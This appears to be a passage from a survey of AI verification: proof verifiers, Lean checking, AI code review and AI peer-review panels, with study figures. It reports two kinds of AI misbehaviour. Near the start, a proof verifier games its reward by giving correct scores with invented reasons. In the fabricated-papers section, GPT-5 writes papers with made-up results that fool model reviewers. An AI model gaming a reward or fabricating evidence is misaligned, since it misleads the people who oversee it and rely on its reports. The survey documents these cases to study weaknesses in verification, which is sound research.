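Researchers can also use verdicts on proofs to train the next verifier. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. However, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding its feedback to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before.

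The researchers then used both checkers to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyses the proof *n* times independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes *m* checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1. Otherwise the system discards it or sends it to an expert.

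Suppose *n* is eight and *k* is two, and a proof gets a 0 from three analyses and a 1 from the other five. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three, the label is 0. If it confirms only one, the case is undecided, and if it confirms none, the label is 1. A minority of analyses can therefore reject a proof, but their objections count only if a second panel confirms them.

Shao and colleagues used the labels to train a better verifier, then used its scores as the reward for training the generator. The improved generator wrote proofs whose faults were harder to find, and these proofs were labeled next. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. But if all *n* analyses miss a fault, the proof is labeled 1, and the next verifier learns to pass similar proofs.

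For the hardest contest problems, the finished model kept a pool of proofs, starting with 64, and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that the model solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks. These results don't give a false acceptance rate, because experts marked only the top proof for each of 24 problems. Dang and colleagues put the maximum budget at over $3,000 per problem.

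### How often models pass flawed proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both error rates on 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by models and labelled by mathematicians. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the checking model's reasons agreed with the mathematicians'.

| Reviewer | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
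|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections gave the wrong reason, which would mislead a generator trying to repair the proof. Most of the faults it missed were bad reasoning steps or gaps in the argument's structure. When it rejected a valid proof, it was nearly always because it was too strict, for example in objecting to a conventional omission. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports the same excessive strictness in models judging research-level lemmas.

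These rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed. The reviewers also date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Kong and colleagues then trained a verifier, using a reward for sound reasons similar to DeepSeek's. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it rejected 77.0% of flawed proofs and accepted 81.4% of valid ones. Requiring a proof to pass eight separate checks changed these figures to 85.0% and 79.4%. If the checks had been independent, fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 would have passed all eight, but so would only 19% of valid proofs. In practice, eight runs of the same model mostly gave the same verdict, so the stricter rule rejected few additional valid proofs but still accepted 15% of flawed ones.

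Human graders don't always agree on a proof's mark. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and gave 48 of these solutions to two experts, who marked each one out of seven. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks as well as the experts agreed with each other.

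Some test cases don't require an expert to read a proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asks models to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so a panel's owner could use such proofs to estimate the panel's false acceptance rate.

### Voting on each alleged fault

As in the shop case, judging a specific objection is easier than searching for one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a method based on this difference. One model splits the proof into parts and lists possible errors in each part and in the whole. A validator then judges each alleged error 16 times, with the full proof in view, as unreal, minor or fatal. The proof's score is the highest share of "fatal" votes for any one alleged error, and the system rejects the proof if that score reaches a threshold.

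Nie and colleagues compared this with 16 votes on the whole proof. They deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the reviewer to solve. The table shows the share of wrong proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected when the threshold was set so that it rejected at most 5% of correct ones.

| Source of proofs | Votes on the whole proof | Votes on each alleged fault | With a specially trained validator |
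|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam contest | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, recent hard problems | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Adding more votes on the whole proof stopped helping after a point. OSVerify makes many more calls per vote, but on the research problems it also did better when both methods had the same token budget. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for testing, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

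The gain matters most when correct proofs are rare. If one proof in 20 is correct and the Putnam figures hold, an expert who reads every proof the panel passes will read about 13 proofs for each correct one when reviewers vote on the whole proof, and seven when they vote on each fault.

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each presented as solving a central problem in its area. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions held after revision. In a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, it found an error that had been missed by people and by 12 rounds of AI review using two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro.

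### What a formal proof checker settles

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a program called the *kernel* checks every step against fixed rules. *FormalProofBench* (2026) tests models on problems in ordinary language, each paired with a formal statement that the model must prove. The kernel checks the proof, so a faulty argument gets no credit even if it is persuasive.

The kernel settles whether the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but not whether it says what somebody meant. Take the add-one fix for the shop's website. Somebody could state in Lean that the fix always provides enough pages for *n* products:

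*n* ≤ 10 × (*n* / 10 + 1),

where the division drops the remainder, as it does for natural numbers in Lean. This is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Shops with 40 products would still get an empty page, because the statement doesn't forbid one.

People therefore still have to review the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. A blind panel could help by having one reviewer translate the formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original, and another compare the two versions. The panel would still miss an error if both reviewers misread the statement in the same way.

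Formal checking also needs groundwork that some fields lack. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) notes that economists don't yet routinely formalise objects such as equilibria. In its single worked example, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results and a second model, OpenAI's Codex, tried to refute them, which caught three false claims. A run with no second model produced the most polished text, which was also the least checked.

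### Models, Lean and people together

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. Roughly, it states that if such a polynomial has low degree and its output varies enough, at least one input must substantially influence the output. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Scott Aaronson recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong.

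In November 2026, the research company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its system found the proof by running instances of a non-public Anthropic model, and the proof is fully formalised in Lean. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the system improved its first proof twice, and every version passed Lean. The report adds that Jim Halverson then checked the argument, the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the formal version, and four researchers who had earlier proved a special case began preparing a shorter account for other mathematicians.

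Lean checks every step, so a repeat of the 2019 failure is very unlikely. People can confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture and explain why the conjecture is true. The new proof's practical meaning for quantum computing also depends on human work, an earlier theorem in which Aaronson and Ambainis showed that the conjecture rules out very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions on most inputs.

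The invariant subspace problem shows how much can depend on the wording of a statement. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Suppose a model's formal statement of the problem mistakenly allowed real two-dimensional spaces. The model could then offer a 90-degree rotation of the plane as a counterexample, because it maps no line through the origin to itself. A proof checker would accept the proof, but it would not resolve the original problem.

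Specialists can read a short proof in full, but the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read all of that, so people have to focus on checking the statement, definitions and assumptions, and rely on Lean to check the steps.

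## Checking computer code

Code has an advantage over a proof written in ordinary language because people can run it and see what happens. Still, most AI code review consists of models reading the code. One widely used example comes from Anthropic.

### How Anthropic's tools review a change

Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin, an add-on for the programming assistant Claude Code, has more than 438,000 installations. It reviews *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, in four steps:

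1. The plugin skips pull requests that are closed, still in draft, automated or already reviewed.
2. Five reviewers read the change in parallel, each with a different brief. One looks for bugs. The others check the change against the project's written instructions, the code's history, comments on earlier pull requests, and the explanatory comments in the code.
3. Each finding receives a confidence score from 0 to 100.
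4. The plugin posts the findings that score at least 80 and discards the rest. Users can change this threshold.

The five reviewers don't vote on a shared question, so the developer can still learn of a fault that only one of them notices. In the shop case, the developer would see the objection about 40 products if it scored 85 but not if it scored 75, whatever the other four thought. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the score, and some models' stated confidence is barely better than guessing.

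In March 2026 Anthropic launched a managed service, also called Code Review. Several agents each look for a different kind of problem in a code change and the surrounding code. A separate step then checks each suspected bug "against actual code behavior" to remove false alarms. The service merges duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a deeper version that reports a bug only after reproducing it independently.

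These gates accept findings but don't approve the change. The managed service always gives GitHub, the site that hosts the code, a neutral result, even if it has found a serious bug or stopped with an error. A team can add its own rule that blocks a change when the service reports an important bug. A change with no findings then goes through, even if the review stopped before it could report any, so the rule should at least check that the review finished.

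Anthropic reports that 54% of its own pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before it used the service. Its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. Reviews produced findings for 84% of changes with more than 1,000 altered lines, with an average of 7.5 per change, and for 31% of changes with fewer than 50, with an average of 0.5.

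More comments don't necessarily mean fewer bugs. Engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, so the true share of wrong findings could well be above 1%. For similar reasons, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) recommends treating the acceptance of a comment as a sign of how developers respond, not as a measure of precision.

The most important missing figure is the number of bugs the service overlooks. Suppose ten changes in 100 contain a serious bug, and two tools check them without raising any false alarms. Engineers would mark none of either tool's findings as incorrect. But a tool that catches 72% of the bugs would leave about three among the 93 changes it doesn't flag, while one that catches 8% would leave about nine among 99. Both catch rates are close to results from independent tests of other tools.

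### Counting the bugs that reviewers miss

To count the bugs that reviewers miss, researchers need code changes that they know contain bugs. They can find a fixed bug in a project's history, trace it to the change that introduced it, and give that change to a reviewer without mentioning the bug.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 such changes from 98 public projects for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. The best single reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five findings 71.9% of the time, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, and 64.2% of those they had missed. Detection was up to 25.5% lower on another 800 changes from two large private codebases, partly because fewer of the bugs there were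 visible in the changed lines themselves (22.8%, compared with 46.1% in the public projects).

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured both how many known bugs a reviewer found and how many of its comments were useful. On 174 changes, the best reviewers found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. Two other reviewers found about the same number of bugs, but their shares of useful comments differed by 17 points, so neither measure can replace the other. Detection rates were low partly because the models were older. The simpler reviewers also made only a single pass over the changed lines, while Yang and colleagues' reviewers could search the whole project.

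Adding reviewers helps a little. When Yang and colleagues had a lead model combine five independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, detection rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points, at about 5.5 times the cost. Telling a single reviewer to be more comprehensive raised detection by 5.3 points with little change in cost. Three reviews by different models did slightly worse than three by the same model. In the arrangement closest to Anthropic's, a lead model gave its helpers different things to look for. This arrangement found 3.7 points fewer of the bugs that people had caught, but 6.0 points more of the bugs they had missed.

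Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. The comprehensive reviewer listed roughly 50% more findings per change, and some of the extra findings may have been wrong.

Other experiments measured whether review improved the finished code and also found small gains. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a model revised its solutions to programming problems after feedback from one or two separate reviewers. It solved 77% with one reviewer and 75% with two, and neither result differed from working without review by more than chance could explain. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared 17 ways of checking a coding model's work, using seven models. A separate critic gave better value than a gate that stops the model from declaring its work finished. Adding critics or rounds raised average accuracy by at most 3.5 points.

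There is stronger evidence for a second step that tries to refute each finding, as Anthropic's service does. Most of it comes from searches for security flaws:

- *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tests a tool on programs that handle money on the Ethereum network. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, 86% of the tool's reports were false without the second step and 49% with it. The step also discarded some real flaws.
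- In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), three specialist reviewers flagged every flawed code sample, but also 119 of 130 sound ones. A verifier from a different model family cut the false alarms to 78 and lost none of the real flaws.
- *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) reports an experiment on a security-testing agent whose design the researchers had registered in advance. Typically 47% of the agent's reports were correct with the checking stage and 35% without it. The share of known flaws that it found didn't change significantly.

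These filters removed many false alarms, but about half the remaining reports were wrong in two of the three studies. In the other, the verifier still flagged 60% of the sound code samples. A filter also can't recover a bug that no reviewer proposed.

### What running the code adds

Programs that check code fail in different ways from readers. A *type checker* looks for operations that receive the wrong kind of value, such as text instead of a number. It doesn't need anyone to choose good inputs, but it would accept the shop's fix, because four and five are both numbers. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so the fix would also pass a test with 43 products.

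A *fuzzer* automatically generates large numbers of inputs. Given the rule that no page may be empty, it would probably find the shop's fault in seconds. One product count in ten is a multiple of ten and would trigger the fault, so 50 random counts would miss it only about 0.5% of the time. Without that rule, the fuzzer would detect only crashes and find nothing. The faults it misses depend on the rules people give it, so it should share fewer blind spots with the reviewers than another model would.

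Another way to check a reported bug is to reproduce it. In *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026), a model searching telephone carriers' software for security flaws raised 62 false alarms. Adding a second agent, which compared the code with the network's specification, cut the number to 19. Adding a third, which wrote attacks and ran them, cut it to 12. The system found the same 15 of 22 known flaws with one, two or three agents.

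Reading therefore removed more false alarms than execution, which removed another seven. The last 12 survived because an attack can trigger a different, real flaw before it reaches the reported one. Reproduction can also fail when the flaw is real. When the researchers gave the attack-writing agent all 22 known flaws, it produced working attacks for only 19, so discarding every bug that couldn't be reproduced would have thrown away three real ones.

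Running code also helped only modestly in *FactReview* (2026), a system that checks the claims in scientific papers. On 28 papers with published code, its rate of wrongly supporting claims was 6.5% when it could run the code and 8.0% when it couldn't.

Model reviewers could run code more often than they do. Yang and colleagues' reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so when they missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file but failed to recognise it. They ran code in 8% of their steps, and doing so sometimes revealed bugs that other reviewers had missed. On a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code, which extracted the video's identifier from only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

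Reviewers who only read code, without running it, can also be too trusting. In one change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Blind review doesn't remove this influence if reviewers see the description. Testing the condition would not have depended on the author's account.

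### When tests give the wrong answer

Even a large benchmark's tests miss some problems. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a working patch because of its style, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the tests missed a bug.

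Tests can also be too demanding. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned human reviewers' comments into tests that a program can run. A coding model revised each change according to a tool's review, and the review succeeded if the revised code passed. All the tools together, including Claude Code, solved only about 40% of the tasks. In one failure, a person had objected that a database field was too short and should have no limit. Claude Code also noticed the limit, but suggested doubling or documenting it. The test checked the code for the name of the unlimited field type, so the review failed even though Claude Code had found the problem.

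### Unanimous panels for database queries

In their study of unanimous panels, Ullah and Serwadda had 15 open models write database queries for 82 requests about an online shop, and chose the six most accurate models as reviewers. Every possible panel of one to six reviewers then judged the 492 queries the six had written. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as a human-written query when both were run on ten separately generated databases.

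The researchers scored each panel by the share of right queries it accepted minus the share of wrong ones. A perfect panel scores 1, and one that accepts right and wrong queries equally often scores 0. The best single reviewers scored just under 0.4. The best pairs and trios did slightly better and accepted nearly all the right queries, but some accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The stricter panels of four and five did not score much higher, so adding reviewers did little to help a panel tell right queries from wrong ones.

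Results also depended on which model wrote the query. The largest gpt-oss model, reviewing alone, scored above 0.8 on queries by CodeLlama, the weakest of the six generators, while CodeLlama scored about 0 on the same queries. Strong models often reviewed their own work well, so the researchers recommend testing a panel on queries from the generator it will check, both with and without that generator as a member. However, five of the six generators answered nearly every request correctly, which left few wrong queries for measuring false acceptances.

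Testing a query on ten databases can also miss an error. Suppose a user requests all customers with at least five orders, and the query returns only those with more than five. If no customer in any of the databases has exactly five orders, the results match those of a correct query, and the faulty query counts as correct. If a panel rejects it, the rejection is then counted as false.

The study used one database design and tested only one voting rule, unanimity. Its labelling method, which relies on executing queries, also needs a human-written query for every request. A company that already had those queries wouldn't need a model to write new ones, so the method can be used to evaluate a panel but not to replace it.

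### The regress argument

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, argues that the problem of labels undermines the whole practice of using models to judge models. Measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires knowing the right answers, and tests supply only some of them because they miss bugs. Getting more requires either better tests, whose absence is the problem the reviewer was meant to solve, or a stronger judge, whose accuracy is just as uncertain. Checking that judge would require another judge, which leads to an infinite regress.

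Kadaboina ran a small experiment with 100 short programs and a deliberately broken version of each. Three panels of three reviewers judged them all. The table shows the results for different numbers of votes needed to reject a program.

| Panel | Votes needed to reject | Broken programs passed | "Correct" programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three identical runs | 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 51% |
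| Three Anthropic models | 1 | 1% | 54% |
| Three Anthropic models | 2 | 2% | 27% |
| Three Anthropic models | 3 | 12% | 10% |
| Models from three companies | 1 | 0% | 79% |
| Models from three companies | 2 | 2% | 47% |
| Models from three companies | 3 | 17% | 25% |

The three-company panel included weaker models, so the table is not evidence against mixing models from different companies. The labels seem to matter as much as the panel. With two votes needed, the Anthropic panel rejected 5% of the programs labeled correct in one collection and about 42% of those in another. Some of the second collection's official solutions had real defects that its tests didn't reveal, much like the programs in Farrag's study. It is uncertain how much of the gap these defects explain, because only one person checked the disputed programs, and Kadaboina had chosen the reviewers' prompts using some of the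 same problems.

The regress argument doesn't apply to the column of broken programs, because each one failed a test when it was run and nobody needs a judge to establish that it is broken. The programs in the last column are called "correct" because they passed their tests, but they may still contain bugs. Researchers can therefore measure how often a panel misses known bugs more reliably than how often it raises false alarms. The same is true of errors that researchers plant themselves, as Song did, though planted and known bugs may be easier to find than bugs nobody has noticed.

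Researchers can also give the judge an easier question than the reviewer had. Yang and colleagues used three models to decide whether a review described the known bug. Comparing two descriptions is much easier than finding the bug, and the models agreed almost perfectly with people on a sample of 40 reviews. Pereira and colleagues' judges also had to decide whether a comment was useful, and those decisions are harder to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority view of three developers on 71.7% of 60 comments, and the developers often disagreed with one another.

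*ABSENTIA* (2026) is a tool that looks for missing permission checks in web applications. Adding a step that tried to refute each finding raised the share of correct reports from 40.5% to 50.8%, according to a Claude Opus 4.8 judge that read the code. A human expert then reviewed 73 findings without knowing the judge's verdicts, but the sample was too small to confirm the improvement.

In practice, the regress can stop once the remaining uncertainty is small enough. The shop's developers can't spend a day testing every fix, but they could test 50 accepted fixes that thoroughly to estimate roughly how often the panel is wrong.

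Kadaboina proposes taking models out of the final check where possible. Each claim comes with a record of its source, and an ordinary program checks the claim against that source. Kadaboina accepts that this can confirm what a decision was based on, but not that the decision was right. In the shop case, a program can confirm that the fix produces five pages for 40 products. Somebody still has to decide that four is the right number, and the advertisement after the last product would change that number.

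## Judging work that has no agreed test

Whether a research paper is important enough to publish has no right answer, unlike the number of pages a shop needs once somebody has decided what belongs on them. The labels in a calibration set for this kind of work are people's opinions, so a threshold can only limit how often the panel disagrees with those people.

### How well people agree with each other

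In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026). *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers in 2021, which is consistent with that finding. If each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and 12 are on both lists, each has rejected half of the papers the other accepted, and they disagree on 24% of all the papers.

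If we treat the first committee's decisions as correct, the second committee's accepted-error rate is about 50%. A panel of models that had to fill the same number of places could hardly keep its rate under 10% by this standard, however good it was.

The result also depends on who supplies the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only at 0.03–0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the gap. The two groups apparently valued different things, and a threshold fitted to one would be of little use for the other.

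Averaging several people's ratings into one label can make a model look better than people. Suppose half the variation in each person's ratings reflects quality and half is individual noise. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.50, but one person's ratings correlate at 0.65 with the average of five others, because averaging cancels much of the noise. A model exactly as good as one person would also correlate at 0.65 with that average, and would seem better than people if that figure were compared with the 0.50 between two people.

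*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by comparing each person with the pooled ratings of the others. The paper applies the correction to three collections of ratings of code and of text about code. The best model reviewers from the original studies all scored below people overall, and three newer models were not consistently better. People often disagreed with each other, too. On nearly half of the messages describing code changes, the six raters' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

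### Eight models review 1,404 papers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) tested panels of up to eight models, each from a different family, on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. It compared the models with records of what people did at four stages: the first separate reviews, the authors' reply, the reviewers' discussion, and the decision by the area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews.

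Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other people's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, which is about as low as the effective numbers of votes on other tasks. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

Some of this overlap may come from the labels, since all eight models look wrong when a paper's human reviewers were unusually harsh or kind. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 72 confident errors on cases with several human raters. Other models often repeated these errors, but the raters had been unanimous on only ten of the 72.

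Even when Mueller and colleagues pooled all eight models' reviews, the models missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This doesn't show that people review better, because the figure leaves out valid points that only the models raised, and people also miss many of each other's points. In Kim and colleagues' study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of another's criticisms, and one AI reviewer raised 27.1%. One likely reason the pooled models still missed so much is that AI reviewers tend to repeat each other's points. In the same study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of people.

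Reading each other's reviews didn't help the models. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), their ratings converged through the later stages without getting closer to people's. The models kept their shared errors, much as models do in debate. The researchers also had nine models act as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. The human reviews had an advantage because the real area chairs had based their decisions on them.

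Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Both matter, because adding random noise to every score would make the reviewers' errors less alike but the scores worse. The researchers consider current AI reviews useful for raising concerns, but warn against letting a panel score papers through the whole process without a person involved.

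Other studies are more favourable to AI reviews as advice to authors. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers. On a measure combining correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The model's criticisms were more often important but less often correct than those reviewers' criticisms. The project's web page, *CMU Paper Reviewer*, lists 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, compared with 92.3% for the top-rated human reviewers and 79.1% for the lowest-rated.

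*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with reviews by well-paid experts on 124 papers. GPT-5.5 and a group of former journal editors both preferred Claude's reviews, which also had about a third the rate of incorrect claims. Li objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026) that models reason similarly, and that the editors hadn't read the papers closely enough to judge the reviews' scientific depth. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the model's style to allow for a preference for AI writing, but that can't remove a preference for the same arguments.

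### Fabricated papers

These studies all used real submissions, but *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 write papers with invented results, without running any experiments. The papers relied on presentation, for example by claiming dramatic gains, including only flattering comparisons, or making the statistics look careful. Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored each paper, and the panel accepted it if the average score met a threshold.

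The researchers fitted two thresholds on 200 real submissions to another conference, ICLR. At a threshold of 7, chosen to match ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%, the panel accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how they were presented. At 6.67, where the researchers estimated that people would accept at least half of the qualifying papers, the panel accepted 49% to 82%. Papers that claimed dramatic gains were accepted most often at both thresholds. Although the thresholds matched human decisions on ordinary submissions, they gave little protection against papers written to impress.

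Between 31% and 52% of the fabricated papers drew an integrity concern from at least one reviewer. But o3, which raised most of these concerns, still gave a passing score to 26–52% of the papers it flagged. When the researchers told the models to look for fabrication while reviewing, the share of papers with a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Half the papers in this test were real, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. Even so, o3 labelled only 67% of the papers correctly as real or fabricated, and the other two models did no better than guessing.

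Jiang and colleagues also derive a formula in which adding reviewers makes a wrong decision exponentially less likely. With *M* independent reviewers whose scores have variance σ² and lie between *a* and *b*, and an expected score at a distance γ from the threshold,

P(wrong decision) ≤ exp(−*M*γ² / (2σ² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)γ)).

"Wrong" here means different from the decision the models' expected score would give, which may itself be wrong about the paper. Suppose the models give a fabricated paper 7.5 on average, the acceptance threshold is 7, and single scores have a standard deviation of one point. If the scores follow a bell curve, one reviewer accepts the paper 69% of the time, the average of three accepts it 81% of the time, and the average of nine accepts it 93% of the time. Averaging cancels random variation but not a misjudgment the reviewers share, so a larger panel accepts this fabricated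 paper more often.

No people reviewed the fabricated papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether human reviewers would have done better. The three reviewers are also old models now. Studies from 2026 test narrower versions of the same weakness. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) had three sizes of Claude 5.5 review 60 recent papers, some with altered numbers. When five numbers were wrong, over 90% of reviews quoted at least one of them, but the score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. Even removing the experiments section and every table lowered the average score by less than 10 points. The scores apparently depended very little on the evidence, even when the written reviews discussed it.

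*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having a model rewrite a paper can significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers by changing the style rather than the science.

Some current models are harsh instead. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all of them. A reviewer that objects to everything would stop fabricated papers too, but its objections would not distinguish them from sound ones. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

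### Splitting a judgment into claims

A program can check numbers directly, so it makes little sense to leave wrong ones to an overall score. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) recommends testing AI reviewers on planted errors instead of on how well they imitate human reviews, because a planted error is a clear target. Many claims in a paper can also be judged right or wrong without relying on taste, and a panel can check those first.

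Citations are the simplest case. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 cited works that don't exist, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. A database search can show whether a cited work exists, but a person or model has to read the work to judge whether it supports the claim.

Arithmetic can expose some errors without the raw data. If 20 people each answer with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. The GRIM test uses this principle, and the program statcheck recalculates published significance tests. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that neither was designed for papers in which a model has invented everything, since invented tables can be consistent.

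A program can check more when it has the data and code. Nguyen and Bagci's tool requires the model writing a paper to attach a short program to each number it adds or changes. The tool runs that program on the raw data and compares the result with the printed number. If the result is 81.8% but the paper has 84.8%, the tool reports the mismatch as soon as the model makes the edit.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer called Skepthical around this kind of division. One part checks citations by retrieving the cited papers, one checks mathematics with algebra software, one checks numbers by running code, and one looks for general problems. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The table compares the share of errors found by Skepthical with the share found by GPT-5.5 working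 alone from detailed instructions.

| Kind of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18.2% | 46.7% | 57.8% | 53.3% |
| Numbers | 79.5% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 73.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% |
| General problems | 72.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| All | 61.3% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

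Reading the cited papers helped Skepthical most in astrophysics, probably because the models had already learned the machine-learning literature. Elsewhere, its specialised parts added little or nothing over a strong single model. On unaltered papers, 2.8% of its reports in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly false. Models made most of these judgments, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

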